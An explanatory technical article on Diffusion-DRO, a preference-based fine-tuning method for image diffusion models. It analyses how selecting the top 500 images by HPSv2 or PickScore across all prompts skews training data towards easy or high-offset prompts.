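# Why easy prompts dominate expert demonstrations in preference-based alignment of generative models

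## Expert demonstrations, preference scores and the concern about simple prompts

Preference-based alignment further trains a generative model that can already produce images or text, so that its outputs are closer to what people like. The evidence of what people like usually comes from comparisons in which someone sees two outputs for the same prompt (the text request given to the model) and picks one.

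Some methods fine-tune the model on a small set of good outputs, treated as expert demonstrations for it to imitate, instead of training on the comparisons directly. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) proposed one such method for image models, Diffusion-DRO, in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*. Other image generators made its "expert" images, and an automatic scorer chose them. In an appendix, Wu, Ruan and colleagues concede that simple prompts may supply too many of these images, and that the fine-tuned model may then do well only in limited domains.

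### How a diffusion model learns and generates

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from pictures in small steps. Training needs a large collection of images with captions. At each training step the program takes an image $x_0$ with its caption $c$, draws a time step $t$ at random, and mixes the image with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

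The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ ranges from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the caption, and has to guess which noise went in. The loss is the squared error of that guess:

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, got this simple form by dropping the weights that a stricter derivation gives to the time steps. Without those weights, nearly clean images count for less, so training concentrates on heavily noised ones, where the task is harder.

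Generation runs in the opposite direction. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) describes sampling as starting from pure noise $x_T$ and repeatedly predicting a slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$ from $x_t$ until the image is finished. The prompt goes into the network at every step and steers the result. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt, often of different quality, and selection methods rely on this variation.

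### Preference pairs and the scorers that come from them

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two outputs and a label for the output that a person preferred. To get from such labels to a number for each output, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every output a score $s$ and makes the chance that A beats B depend on the difference between the two scores:

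$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid c) = \sigma\big(s(c,A) - s(c,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. A preference scorer is a network that computes $s$ from a prompt and an output. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log\sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})$ over all pairs.

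PickScore is one such scorer, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Pick-a-Pic*. They built it from CLIP, a model with one encoder for text and one for images. The score is the inner product of the two encoders' output vectors, times a learned constant. In training, a tie counts as half a win for each image. On 500 held-out examples, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human annotators, who did not know what the prompt's writer had in mind, and 56.8% for random guessing (the measure gives half marks for some ties). Kirstain and colleagues call this result superhuman. The comparison supports that description, but individual predictions are still often wrong. They also observed that PickScore sometimes favours a more attractive picture over one that follows the prompt more faithfully.

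HPSv2, the other scorer that matters for Diffusion-DRO, is also a fine-tuned CLIP. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023; a different Wu from the Diffusion-DRO one) hired contractors to rank groups of images, each group made from a single prompt. The training data contain 107,515 groups of four images, and each ranking yields six pairs, for a total of 645,090 comparisons. Agreement between annotators was 93.1% for comparisons of GLIDE with Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. This is roughly what the Bradley-Terry model implies, since a small gap in quality should split choices almost evenly.

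In both datasets, the two images in a pair share a prompt, so no one had to compare images from different prompts, such as a good picture of a cat and a good picture of a castle.

### Three ways to train on preferences

The standard route from a scorer to a better model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scorer acts as a reward $r$, and training looks for the model $p_\theta$ that maximises

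$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for moving. This kind of reinforcement learning can be unstable, and it can drift towards outputs that exploit flaws in the scorer. Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and inverse reinforcement learning are three alternatives.

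Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest of them. One keeps the good outputs and continues ordinary training on those alone, which for a diffusion model means the same noise-prediction loss as before:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(c,x_0)\,\in\,\text{selected}}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024), a paper on language models, identifies SFT with behaviour cloning, the robotics practice of copying a demonstrator's actions directly. It shows that SFT minimises a divergence that penalises the model wherever it gives a demonstration low probability. The model is therefore trained to cover everything in the demonstration set, and outputs outside the set have no direct influence on the loss. A prompt with ten selected images also contributes ten times as many terms to the averaged loss as a prompt with one. *Reinforcement Learning-driven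 Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler variant, reward-weighted fine-tuning, which multiplies each image's loss by its estimated reward. Selection is the special case where the weight is 1 for the images kept and 0 for the rest.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on the pairs themselves. The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, whose best solution has a known form:

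$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$. The term $Z(c)$ is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. Both images in a pair have the same prompt, so when one puts the two rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and subtracts, $Z(c)$ cancels. What remains is a loss with no separate scorer in it, where $x^w$ is the winner and $x^l$ the loser:

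$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

Minimising the DPO loss raises the winner's probability, relative to the original model, by more than the loser's. This is harder to apply to diffusion models, because the exact probability of a finished image depends on every noisy path that could have led to it. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) was the first method to adapt DPO to these models. It breaks the loss into single denoising steps and compares the noise-prediction errors on the winner and the loser (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*).

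Inverse reinforcement learning needs no losers. It starts from demonstrations and infers a reward that would make sense of them, namely one under which the demonstrations $\bar{x}$ score at least as well on average as the model's own outputs $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}\,\sim\,\text{demonstrations}}\big[r(c,\bar{x})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,p_\theta}\big[r(c,x)\big]$$

In the classical version, one then trains the model to increase that reward, infers a new reward, and repeats. Diffusion-DRO combines the two steps into one loss, with the model's own images as the negative examples. Sun and van der Schaar give a reason to prefer inverse reinforcement learning over plain copying. A model that only copies learns from situations the demonstrator produced, but in use it has to continue from its own unfinished outputs, which may look different. Inverse reinforcement learning exposes the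 model to such outputs by having it generate them during training.

They also argue that demonstrations are generally better than preference pairs because they are less noisy, do not require asking annotators repeated questions, and do not rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. These advantages seem much weaker for Diffusion-DRO. Wu and colleagues had no human demonstrations, so they simulated some by scoring existing images with HPSv2 or PickScore and keeping the top 500 by default. The loss no longer contains a reward model, which they present as a gain, but a scorer still chose the training data, and this reintroduces the annotators' noise and the Bradley-Terry assumption.

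### Pick-a-Pic v2

The images come from Pick-a-Pic v2, a public dataset collected through a web application by Kirstain and colleagues. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user keeps comparing images until they change the prompt. One prompt can therefore produce many comparisons, and the same image can win several of them. The dataset's first version had 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts.

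The second version is considerably larger. Its training set contains 959,040 preference pairs and 1,029,802 unique text-image pairs, according to the Diffusion-DRO paper by Wu and colleagues. A preference pair is a prompt with two images and a choice between them, while a text-image pair, the unit Diffusion-DRO scores and selects, is a prompt with a single image. There are only slightly more text-image pairs than preference pairs, presumably because most preference pairs add just one new image. Li and colleagues removed the ties, about 12% of the preference pairs by their estimate, and had 851,293 pairs left across 58,960 unique prompts.

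That is about 14 comparisons per prompt on average, but they are probably spread unevenly. According to the HPSv2 paper by Wu and colleagues, 4.7% of the distinct prompts in the first version occurred more than 50 times each, and these prompts accounted for 34.9% of the examples. To correct for this, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example inversely to the frequency of its prompt when they trained PickScore. The first version therefore leaned towards popular prompts before anyone scored an image, and if the second does too, a set selected from it could be lopsided for that reason as well. Popular prompts aren't necessarily easy, since people may return to a prompt because the images keep disappointing them.

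### The limitation in the Diffusion-DRO paper

In Appendix F, Wu and colleagues warn that demonstrations extracted from data may carry distributional biases. They give the example that "simpler prompts tend to yield better outputs" and are therefore more likely to end up as expert data. Diffusion-DRO does not correct for this, and it ignores non-expert data, the outputs that were not selected. They write that this may produce a model that "performs well only in limited domains". In Appendix G, they propose future work on non-expert data, which they suggest could improve performance in underrepresented or sparse regions of the data.

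Earlier in the same paper, Wu and colleagues raise a similar objection to a competing method, Diffusion-KTO, which sorts images into a liked and a disliked set instead of keeping them in pairs. If the disliked set contains many cats, the model may learn to avoid cats. They say their formulation reduces this kind of bias to some extent because it needs no disliked set. But a liked set can also be unbalanced, as they more or less admit in Appendix F.

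The concern bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately:

- Selection is skewed: easy prompts supply more than their share of the chosen images. This is a claim about the data, and one could check it by counting the prompts behind the selection.
- The skew narrows the model. This does not follow from a skewed selection alone, because a model might learn something general from easy prompts, sharper detail for instance, and carry it over to hard ones.
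- The discarded outputs would help. Even if the model does become narrower, this could fail: where every leftover image for a hard prompt is bad, there is nothing to imitate, only something to avoid.

All three claims are stated or suggested in the appendices, but none is tested. The appendices include no breakdown of the prompts behind the 500 images, and the paper's ablation on demonstrations varies the number of training images without examining their spread across prompts. The wording is cautious ("may" appears twice in Appendix F), so this is more a plausible worry from people who know the method well than a finding.

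"Simpler" could also mean short prompts, prompts with few objects, or prompts that a model happens to handle well. These can differ, since a model that does well on a long description of a landscape can fail on a five-word request for an exact number of objects. For selection by score, a prompt is difficult if a given model rarely produces a good output for it, so difficulty depends on the model. According to Li and colleagues, the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 come from SDXL-beta and Dreamlike, whereas Diffusion-DRO fine-tunes the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, for which different prompts may be hard.

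## Why one cut-off across all prompts selects the easy ones

To select images for Diffusion-DRO, Wu and colleagues sort all 1,029,802 text-image pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2's training set by HPSv2 or PickScore and keep the top K, normally 500. The prompt affects an image's score but not which other images it competes with, so a picture of a cat competes with pictures of castles, aircraft and anime characters for the same 500 places. This is global selection, whereas within-prompt selection would rank the cat only against other images for the same prompt.

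The sorting in this step uses only HPSv2 scores, so the human choices in Pick-a-Pic don't directly affect it. An image that lost its comparison can still become an expert demonstration if its score is high enough.

The 500 images are about 0.05% of the pool. Even if each came from a different prompt, they would cover only 0.85% of the 58,960 prompts that Li and colleagues counted. This low coverage does not by itself bias the sample, since 500 images drawn at random would also miss more than 99% of the prompts. But taking the 500 highest-scoring images does bias it if some prompts tend to get higher scores than others.

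### How the cut-off changes the mix of prompts

Keeping the top K is the same as setting a cut-off $\tau$, the score of the K-th image, and keeping everything at or above it. Let $p(c)$ be the share of the pool's images that belong to prompt $c$. Bayes' rule then gives the prompt's share of the selection:

$$p(c \mid \text{selected}) = p(c)\cdot\frac{P(s \ge \tau \mid c)}{P(s \ge \tau)}$$

The denominator is the fraction of the whole pool that passes, about 0.0005 for Diffusion-DRO. The numerator is the fraction of the prompt's own images that pass. If 1% of a prompt's images reach the cut-off, its share grows twentyfold. If none do, the prompt disappears from the training data, however many images it had. Popularity enters separately through $p(c)$, because a prompt that users typed often has more images in the pool and so more chances of a very high score.

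An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half the images come from easy prompts and half from hard ones. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but the mean is +0.5 for easy prompts and −0.5 for hard ones. The groups overlap enough that a random image from a hard prompt outscores one from an easy prompt 24% of the time.

| Share of pool kept | Cut-off | Easy-prompt images that pass | Hard-prompt images that pass | Easy prompts' share of the selection |
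|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 19% | 1.0 | 31% | 6.7% | 82% |
| 3.7% | 2.0 | 6.7% | 0.62% | 91% |
| 0.05% | 3.6 | 0.097% | 0.002% | 98% |

With a selection as strict as Diffusion-DRO's, about 490 of the 500 images would come from easy prompts, although these supplied only half the pool. Dividing one group's normal density by the other's shows why. Among images with a score of exactly $s$, those from easy prompts outnumber those from hard prompts by $e^s$ to 1. The two groups are equally common at a score of 0, but the ratio is about 7 to 1 at a score of 2 and 37 to 1 at 3.6. A higher cut-off therefore keeps only the images with scores at which easy prompts are most overrepresented.

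So stricter selection makes the skew worse, at least when scores vary about equally within easy and hard prompts. But if the standard deviation for hard prompts were 1.5 instead of 1, easy prompts would still make up 65% of the top 19%, but only 11% of the top 0.05%, because hard prompts would produce more exceptional images as well as more bad ones. This could happen with image models, which can fail at a difficult prompt several times and then produce something striking. Wu and colleagues do not report how much scores vary within individual prompts, so the extreme figures in the table depend on an assumption that nobody has checked for Pick-a-Pic v2.

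A pass/fail test produces the same kind of skew without any ranking. Suppose a program generates the same number of outputs for every prompt and keeps those that pass, such as answers to a mathematics problem that match the known solution. Each prompt's share of the kept data is proportional to its pass rate. With ten outputs per prompt, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 contributes nine examples on average. That is 18 times as many as a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05, which has a 60% chance of contributing none.

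### How much scores depend on the prompt

All of this requires prompts to differ in their typical scores. In the invented example, the difference between easy and hard prompts accounts for 20% of the variance in scores. The real figure is probably higher for the scorers that Diffusion-DRO uses, and published results give a rough lower bound.

On the 500 prompts of the Pick-a-Pic v2 test set, Wu and colleagues report a mean PickScore of 20.68 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 21.52 for Diffusion-DRO, with standard deviations of 1.36 and 1.42. For each prompt, they generated five images with each model and compared the two images with the median PickScores. Diffusion-DRO won 87.8% of these comparisons. If all the spread in scores came from random variation in image generation and none from the prompt, a lead of 0.84 would give a win rate of only about 79%.

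The actual rate is higher because two images for the same prompt tend to have similar scores, so a modest lead wins most comparisons. A rate of 87.8% implies that at least about half the variance in PickScore lies between prompts. The same calculation for HPSv2 also gives about half. It uses the version of Diffusion-DRO trained on PickScore's selection, which raised the mean from 26.88 to 28.38 and had a win rate of 94.8%.

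This estimate is crude because it assumes normal distributions and independently generated images. It also describes images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its fine-tuned version, whereas the training pool came from SDXL-beta and Dreamlike. But if the pool is at all similar, the top 500 images are a very unusual set. If half the variance is between prompts and the distributions are normal, the average image in the top 0.05% would come from a prompt whose typical score is about 2.5 standard deviations above that of the average prompt. Only about 0.6% of prompts score that high. These figures are unreliable, since real scores rarely follow a normal curve so far from the mean, but the prompt clearly has a large influence on which images reach the top.

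A prompt can have a higher typical score because the model handles it better, or because the scorer systematically gives its images higher scores regardless of their quality. Global selection treats both cases the same way.

### Complex prompts fail more often

There is good evidence that image models handle some prompts much better than others, mostly from benchmarks that test whether an image contains what the prompt describes. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts written from templates by their number of "atoms", which are the objects, attributes and relations that an image must show correctly. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The benchmark has 800 prompts, 100 at each level from three to ten atoms. For half of the prompts, people went through a checklist for each image, and an image counted as correct only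 if every atom was right.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded on 2.5% of the prompts, SDXL on 4.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on 31.0%. Qwen-Image had the best result, 35.8%, but only after a language model rewrote the prompts in more detail. The average success rate of the four strongest models fell steeply as the number of atoms rose, and was close to zero for the most complex prompts. Counting, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing" were the hardest. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly relative to each other only 60% of the time.

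Much of the decline follows from multiplying the success rates of individual atoms. Qwen-Image got 85.3% of atoms right in its best setting. If each atom succeeded independently at that rate, a three-atom prompt would be entirely right 62% of the time and a ten-atom prompt 20% of the time. The average over all eight levels would be 38%, close to the 35.8% that Kamath and colleagues measured. A model can therefore be quite good at every part of a prompt and still rarely satisfy a long one. The near-zero results on the longest prompts suggest that the parts also become harder in combination, for instance when the model gives one object's colour to another.

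*Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) contains a smaller test with the same pattern. To check an automatic measure, one author judged by hand whether images showed every spatial relation in the prompt. The success rate fell from 29% with three objects and two relations to 12% with four objects and three relations, and to 7% with five objects and three relations.

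Kamath and colleagues made these prompts by combining objects and attributes at random, so they include requests that are not typical of what people type into an image generator, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Some of the failures may be due to the strange combinations rather than the length of the prompts, so the success rates are weak evidence of how models do on the average Pick-a-Pic prompt. The decline in success with complexity is more informative, since the same random procedure produced the prompts at every level.

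The original GenEval benchmark (2023) is less reliable for recent models but breaks down results by type of prompt. Its score is the fraction of images that pass an automatic check. The SDXL figures come from *DraCo* (2025), which introduces a method for generating rare concepts. The figures for Qwen-Image and Nucleus-Image come from *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which introduces the model of that name.

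| Type of prompt | SDXL | Qwen-Image | Nucleus-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Colours | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

SDXL is the most relevant of the three because it is the finished version of one of the models that generated the Pick-a-Pic v2 images. It almost always drew a single object correctly but put two objects in the right positions only 15% of the time. If someone generated equally many SDXL images for each of the six prompt types and kept those that passed, one-object prompts would grow from 17% of the data to 29%, and position prompts would shrink to 4.5%. With Nucleus-Image, the most common type would make up 19% and the rarest 14%, so the skew would nearly disappear on these prompts. The imbalance therefore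 depends on which model produced the outputs, and better models make the selection more even unless some of the prompts are hard for them too.

The automatic check also makes errors. It compares the positions of the boxes an object detector draws around the objects, so it can reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the boxes overlap too much. When Kamath and colleagues had people judge the same benchmark, they rated SDXL 3.1 percentage points higher than the automatic check did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 17.7 points higher. The gaps in SDXL's results are too large for the check's errors to explain, but those errors might explain some of the remaining gaps for the newer models.

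These benchmarks all measure whether an image is correct, but Diffusion-DRO selects by preference score. PickScore may still give a high score to a beautiful image of four pigs when the prompt asked for three, because it sometimes favours attractive images over faithful ones. Complexity therefore reduces a prompt's chances of selection only to the extent that errors lower the score. This probably weakens the link between complexity and score, though by how much is unclear.

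### Preference data do not fix the scale between prompts

A scorer trained on preference pairs has a more basic problem, which would remain even if it noticed every error. Take a scorer $s$ and add to every score an amount $b(c)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$s'(c,x) = s(c,x) + b(c)$$

The amount $b(c)$ is a prompt offset. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on score differences, and both images in a pair share a prompt, so the offset cancels:

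$$s'(c,A) - s'(c,B) = s(c,A) + b(c) - s(c,B) - b(c) = s(c,A) - s(c,B)$$

The two scorers give the same probability for every pair in the training data, so their training loss is the same, and no number of comparisons within prompts can show which of them is right. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) define two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent functions imply the same preferences, and describe this as a well-known problem with this family of models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, states the same result and describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

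Suppose a scorer gives two cat pictures scores of 2 and 1, and two castle pictures scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Keeping the two highest-scoring images overall selects one cat and one castle. Adding 3 to both castle scores makes them 4.5 and 3.5, so both castles are selected. Subtracting 3 instead selects both cats. In all three cases, the scorer predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring cat to the other with probability 0.73, and likewise for the castles. The three scorers therefore fit the training data equally well, but they select different demonstrations.

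Prompt offsets are harmless in the methods that scorers were mainly built for. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same best model under the RLHF objective. An offset raises the reward of every output for a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which outputs the model should prefer. In DPO it cancels along with the normalising constant $Z(c)$. Nor does it change which of several images for a single prompt scores highest. Offsets influence the result only when a method compares scores from different prompts, as global selection does. High accuracy on held-out preference pairs, even in thorough tests, therefore doesn't show whether a scorer is fit for global selection.

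In practice the offsets are not completely arbitrary. Both scorers come from CLIP, which was originally trained in part to pick the right caption for an image from a large batch. That task compares scores across captions, so the scorers start out with some common scale. But the scale measures how well a text matches a picture, not how good the picture is, and fine-tuning on preferences can distort it without any penalty in the loss. Since one network scores all prompts, similar prompts probably get similar offsets. This may be worse for coverage than random offsets, because it could raise or lower the scores of a whole style or subject together.

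The published averages are consistent with these effects but don't prove them. Wu and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts from the Pick-a-Pic v2 test set and the HPSv2 benchmark, which has 800 prompts each for anime, concept art, paintings and photos. The mean HPSv2 score was 26.88 on the first set and 27.36 on the second. This difference of 0.48 is larger than the 0.34 that Diffusion-DPO gained over Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts. PickScore also rose, by 0.24.

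The benchmark prompts may be easier for the model, or both scorers may rate images for such prompts higher than equally good images for other prompts. The averages are consistent with either explanation. They also combine the four styles, so they cannot show whether HPSv2 favours, for instance, anime over photographs. Separate averages for each style would not settle this either, because anime could score highest if the model were better at anime.

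### Would comparisons between prompts help?

Asking people to compare outputs from different prompts could put rewards on a common scale. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for doing this with language models. They point out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require the two responses to share a prompt, and that sports statisticians have always used it for pairings of all kinds. They want a reward model to order any two outputs correctly, even for different prompts, which is also what global selection needs.

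Their main argument is about noise in the labels. Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and two responses to one prompt from one model are often close. If quality varies around a mean of $\mu_c$ with variance $\sigma^2$ for each prompt, the typical squared difference is

$$2\sigma^2 \ \text{ for the same prompt}, \qquad 2\sigma^2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 \ \text{ for two different prompts.}$$

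Pairs from different prompts differ more in quality on average, so annotators should label more of them correctly. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for any symmetric, bell-shaped distribution of quality. To illustrate the effect of larger differences, they calculate that an annotator of moderate skill would label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and that a tenfold increase in the variance of quality would raise this to 84%.

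Sun and colleagues then tested the idea on two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from six language models. They used existing reward models with added noise in place of human annotators, and trained each new reward model on 40,000 of the resulting comparisons. They then measured the quality of the response it picked from 500 candidates for a prompt. Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts gave better results than training on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when the best of ten responses was paired with the worst.

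These results are encouraging but indirect evidence for global selection. The test only involved choosing among responses to the same prompt, so it did not measure whether the scores had become comparable between prompts. Another weakness is that the simulated annotators were reward models, which compared responses to different prompts by their own scores. If they had learned from same-prompt pairs, as is usual, their scores also contained unknown offsets, which the new reward model would have copied.

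When people compare images from different prompts, the question is ambiguous. Someone who sees a good picture of a cat and a good picture of a castle may judge how well each fits its prompt, or may just like cats. Their labels would determine the offsets, but partly according to which subjects people enjoy. A scorer trained on them could fill the top 500 with popular subjects. This bias differs from the one Wu and colleagues describe, but might not be smaller. Asking annotators how well each image fulfils its own prompt might work better, though this is close to asking for an absolute rating, and preference pairs became popular partly because people find comparisons easier than ratings.

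### High-scoring prompts need not be simple

A prompt's typical score is the typical quality of its images plus the prompt's offset, and global selection depends only on this sum. In the invented example, the difference of 1 between the two groups could come entirely from difficulty or entirely from offsets, and the table would be the same. If the difference in quality were 1 and the offsets favoured hard prompts by 1, the two would cancel and the selection would be balanced by accident. If the offsets favoured hard prompts by 2, hard prompts would dominate.

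This makes Wu and colleagues' explanation, that simpler prompts tend to yield better outputs, plausible but incomplete. The benchmark results support it for prompts with many objects, exact counts or spatial relations, which models like those behind Pick-a-Pic v2 often get wrong. It is less convincing for prompts that are long but not demanding. One example prompt in their paper, "A detailed painting of Atlantis by multiple artists, featuring intricate detailing and vibrant colors", is twice as long as the one about pigs jumping over a sheep, but it contains hardly anything that an image could clearly get wrong. It also describes the kind of picture that people tend to prefer. Prompts like this could be common among the top 500, though they would be classed as complex by a count of words or adjectives.

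Neither the paper nor its project page, *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion* (2025), gives a list or count of the selected prompts. Pick-a-Pic v2 and both scorers are public, so other researchers could repeat the selection. Counting the distinct prompts and comparing their atoms and styles with those of the whole pool would show whether and how the selection is skewed.

Comparing the 500 images that HPSv2 selects with the 500 that PickScore selects would help to find the cause. Real difficulty depends on the prompt and the image model, so it should push both selections towards the same prompts, while the offsets depend on the scorer and may differ between the two. Little overlap in prompts would therefore suggest offsets or noise in the scores. A large overlap would be harder to interpret, because both scorers are derived from CLIP and may favour the same kinds of prompt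 as a result. People would then have to judge whether the images for the selected prompts are really better than those for the prompts left out.

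## What Diffusion-DRO learns from 500 selected images

Whether an unbalanced selection produces an unbalanced model depends on how training uses the 500 images and whether anything else in the loss provides information about prompts with no selected image. Diffusion-DRO also trains with images the model generates during training, which Wu and colleagues present as a remedy for the limits of a fixed dataset. The derivation of the loss shows which of those limits the generated images can remedy.

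### From a ranking condition to a noise-prediction loss

Diffusion-DRO starts from the max-margin condition in inverse reinforcement learning, which requires demonstrations to earn at least as much average reward as the model's own outputs. The classical approach alternates between inferring a reward and training the model. Wu and colleagues consider this alternation unstable and laborious to tune, and they use algebra to remove it.

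They first define the reward for the whole denoising path $x_{0:T}$ instead of the finished image $x_0$, because the probability of a path is much easier to compute. The reward of an image is then the average reward $R$ of the paths that lead to it:

$$r(c,x_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(c,x_{0:T})\big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler penalty now compares paths too. Two models differ at least as much in their paths as in their final images, so the new penalty is never smaller than the old one. This makes the new objective a lower bound on the original.

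The next step uses the same rearrangement as DPO. It writes the reward as the log-ratio of two diffusion models, a trainable one $p_\phi$ and the frozen original $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R_\phi(c,x_{0:T}) = \beta\log\frac{p_\phi(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

For any reward $R$, the best generator is $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}/Z(c)$. When $R = R_\phi$, this simplifies to $p_\phi$, the same network that defines the reward, so only the reward model needs to be trained.

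Substituting $R_\phi$ into the max-margin condition and subtracting one side from the other gives the margin that training should increase. The term $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels because both sides average over the same prompts.

What remains is to turn log-ratios into something a diffusion model can compute. Nobody knows the path by which another generator arrived at a selected image, so Wu and colleagues approximate it by adding noise to the finished image. Each denoising step is Gaussian, which turns the log-ratio of two models into the difference between their squared noise-prediction errors. They leave out $\beta$ and set the weights of the time steps to 1. For a noised expert image $\bar{x}_t$ containing the noise $\bar\epsilon$, the result is

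$$G_{\text{expert}} = \|\bar\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(\bar{x}_t,c,t)\|^2 - \|\bar\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(\bar{x}_t,c,t)\|^2$$

This is the amount by which the trained model beats the original at finding the noise in the expert image. The model's own half-finished image $x_t$ has no known noise, so the prediction of the copy that generated it, $\epsilon_\theta$, serves as the target:

$$G_{\text{own}} = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\phi(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

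The margin is $G_{\text{expert}} - G_{\text{own}}$, and training minimises its negative. Without the terms that don't depend on $\phi$, the loss is

$$\|\bar\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(\bar{x}_t,c,t)\|^2 \;-\; \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\phi(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

The term before the minus sign is the ordinary SFT loss on expert images. The term after it lowers the loss when the trained model's prediction differs from that of the copy that generated the image, so it pushes the model away from its current outputs.

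### The clipping threshold

The push-away part of the loss has no lower bound, so a model could keep lowering its loss by making ever stranger predictions on its own images, without getting any better at the expert images. Diffusion-DPO has a related problem, in that its error on the preferred images can keep growing as long as its error on the rejected ones grows faster. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for this family of methods, describes Diffusion-DPO drifting towards oversaturated or distorted images late in training.

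Wu and colleagues limit the loss with a threshold $m$, which they set to −0.001:

$$L_{\text{TRL}} = \max\big(m,\; -(G_{\text{expert}} - G_{\text{own}})\big)$$

Once the margin for an example exceeds 0.001, the loss is constant and the example no longer changes the model. The stated purpose of this cutoff is to avoid overfitting to examples that the model already ranks correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model's error on a noised expert image is 0.150 and the trained model's is 0.146, so $G_{\text{expert}}$ is 0.004. If $G_{\text{own}}$ is 0.002, the margin is 0.002 and the example is skipped, but if $G_{\text{own}}$ is 0.0035, the margin is 0.0005 and training on it continues.

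### The algorithm

Training starts with two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 besides the frozen original: one to train and one to generate. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a time step $t$, a prompt $c$ and one of the expert images for $c$, and add noise to the image.
2. Run the generating copy on the same prompt, from pure noise down to time step $t$.
3. Compute $G_{\text{expert}}$, $G_{\text{own}}$ and the clipped loss.
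4. Average the loss over a batch of 256 examples and update the trained copy.
5. After every $M$ updates, overwrite the generating copy with the trained one.

Wu and colleagues describe the choice of $M$ as a trade-off. The trained model has little chance to learn the difference between expert images and its own if the generating copy changes too often, but it may overfit to an outdated copy if the changes are too rare. They set $M$ to 1 in all their experiments, so the copy changes as often as possible.

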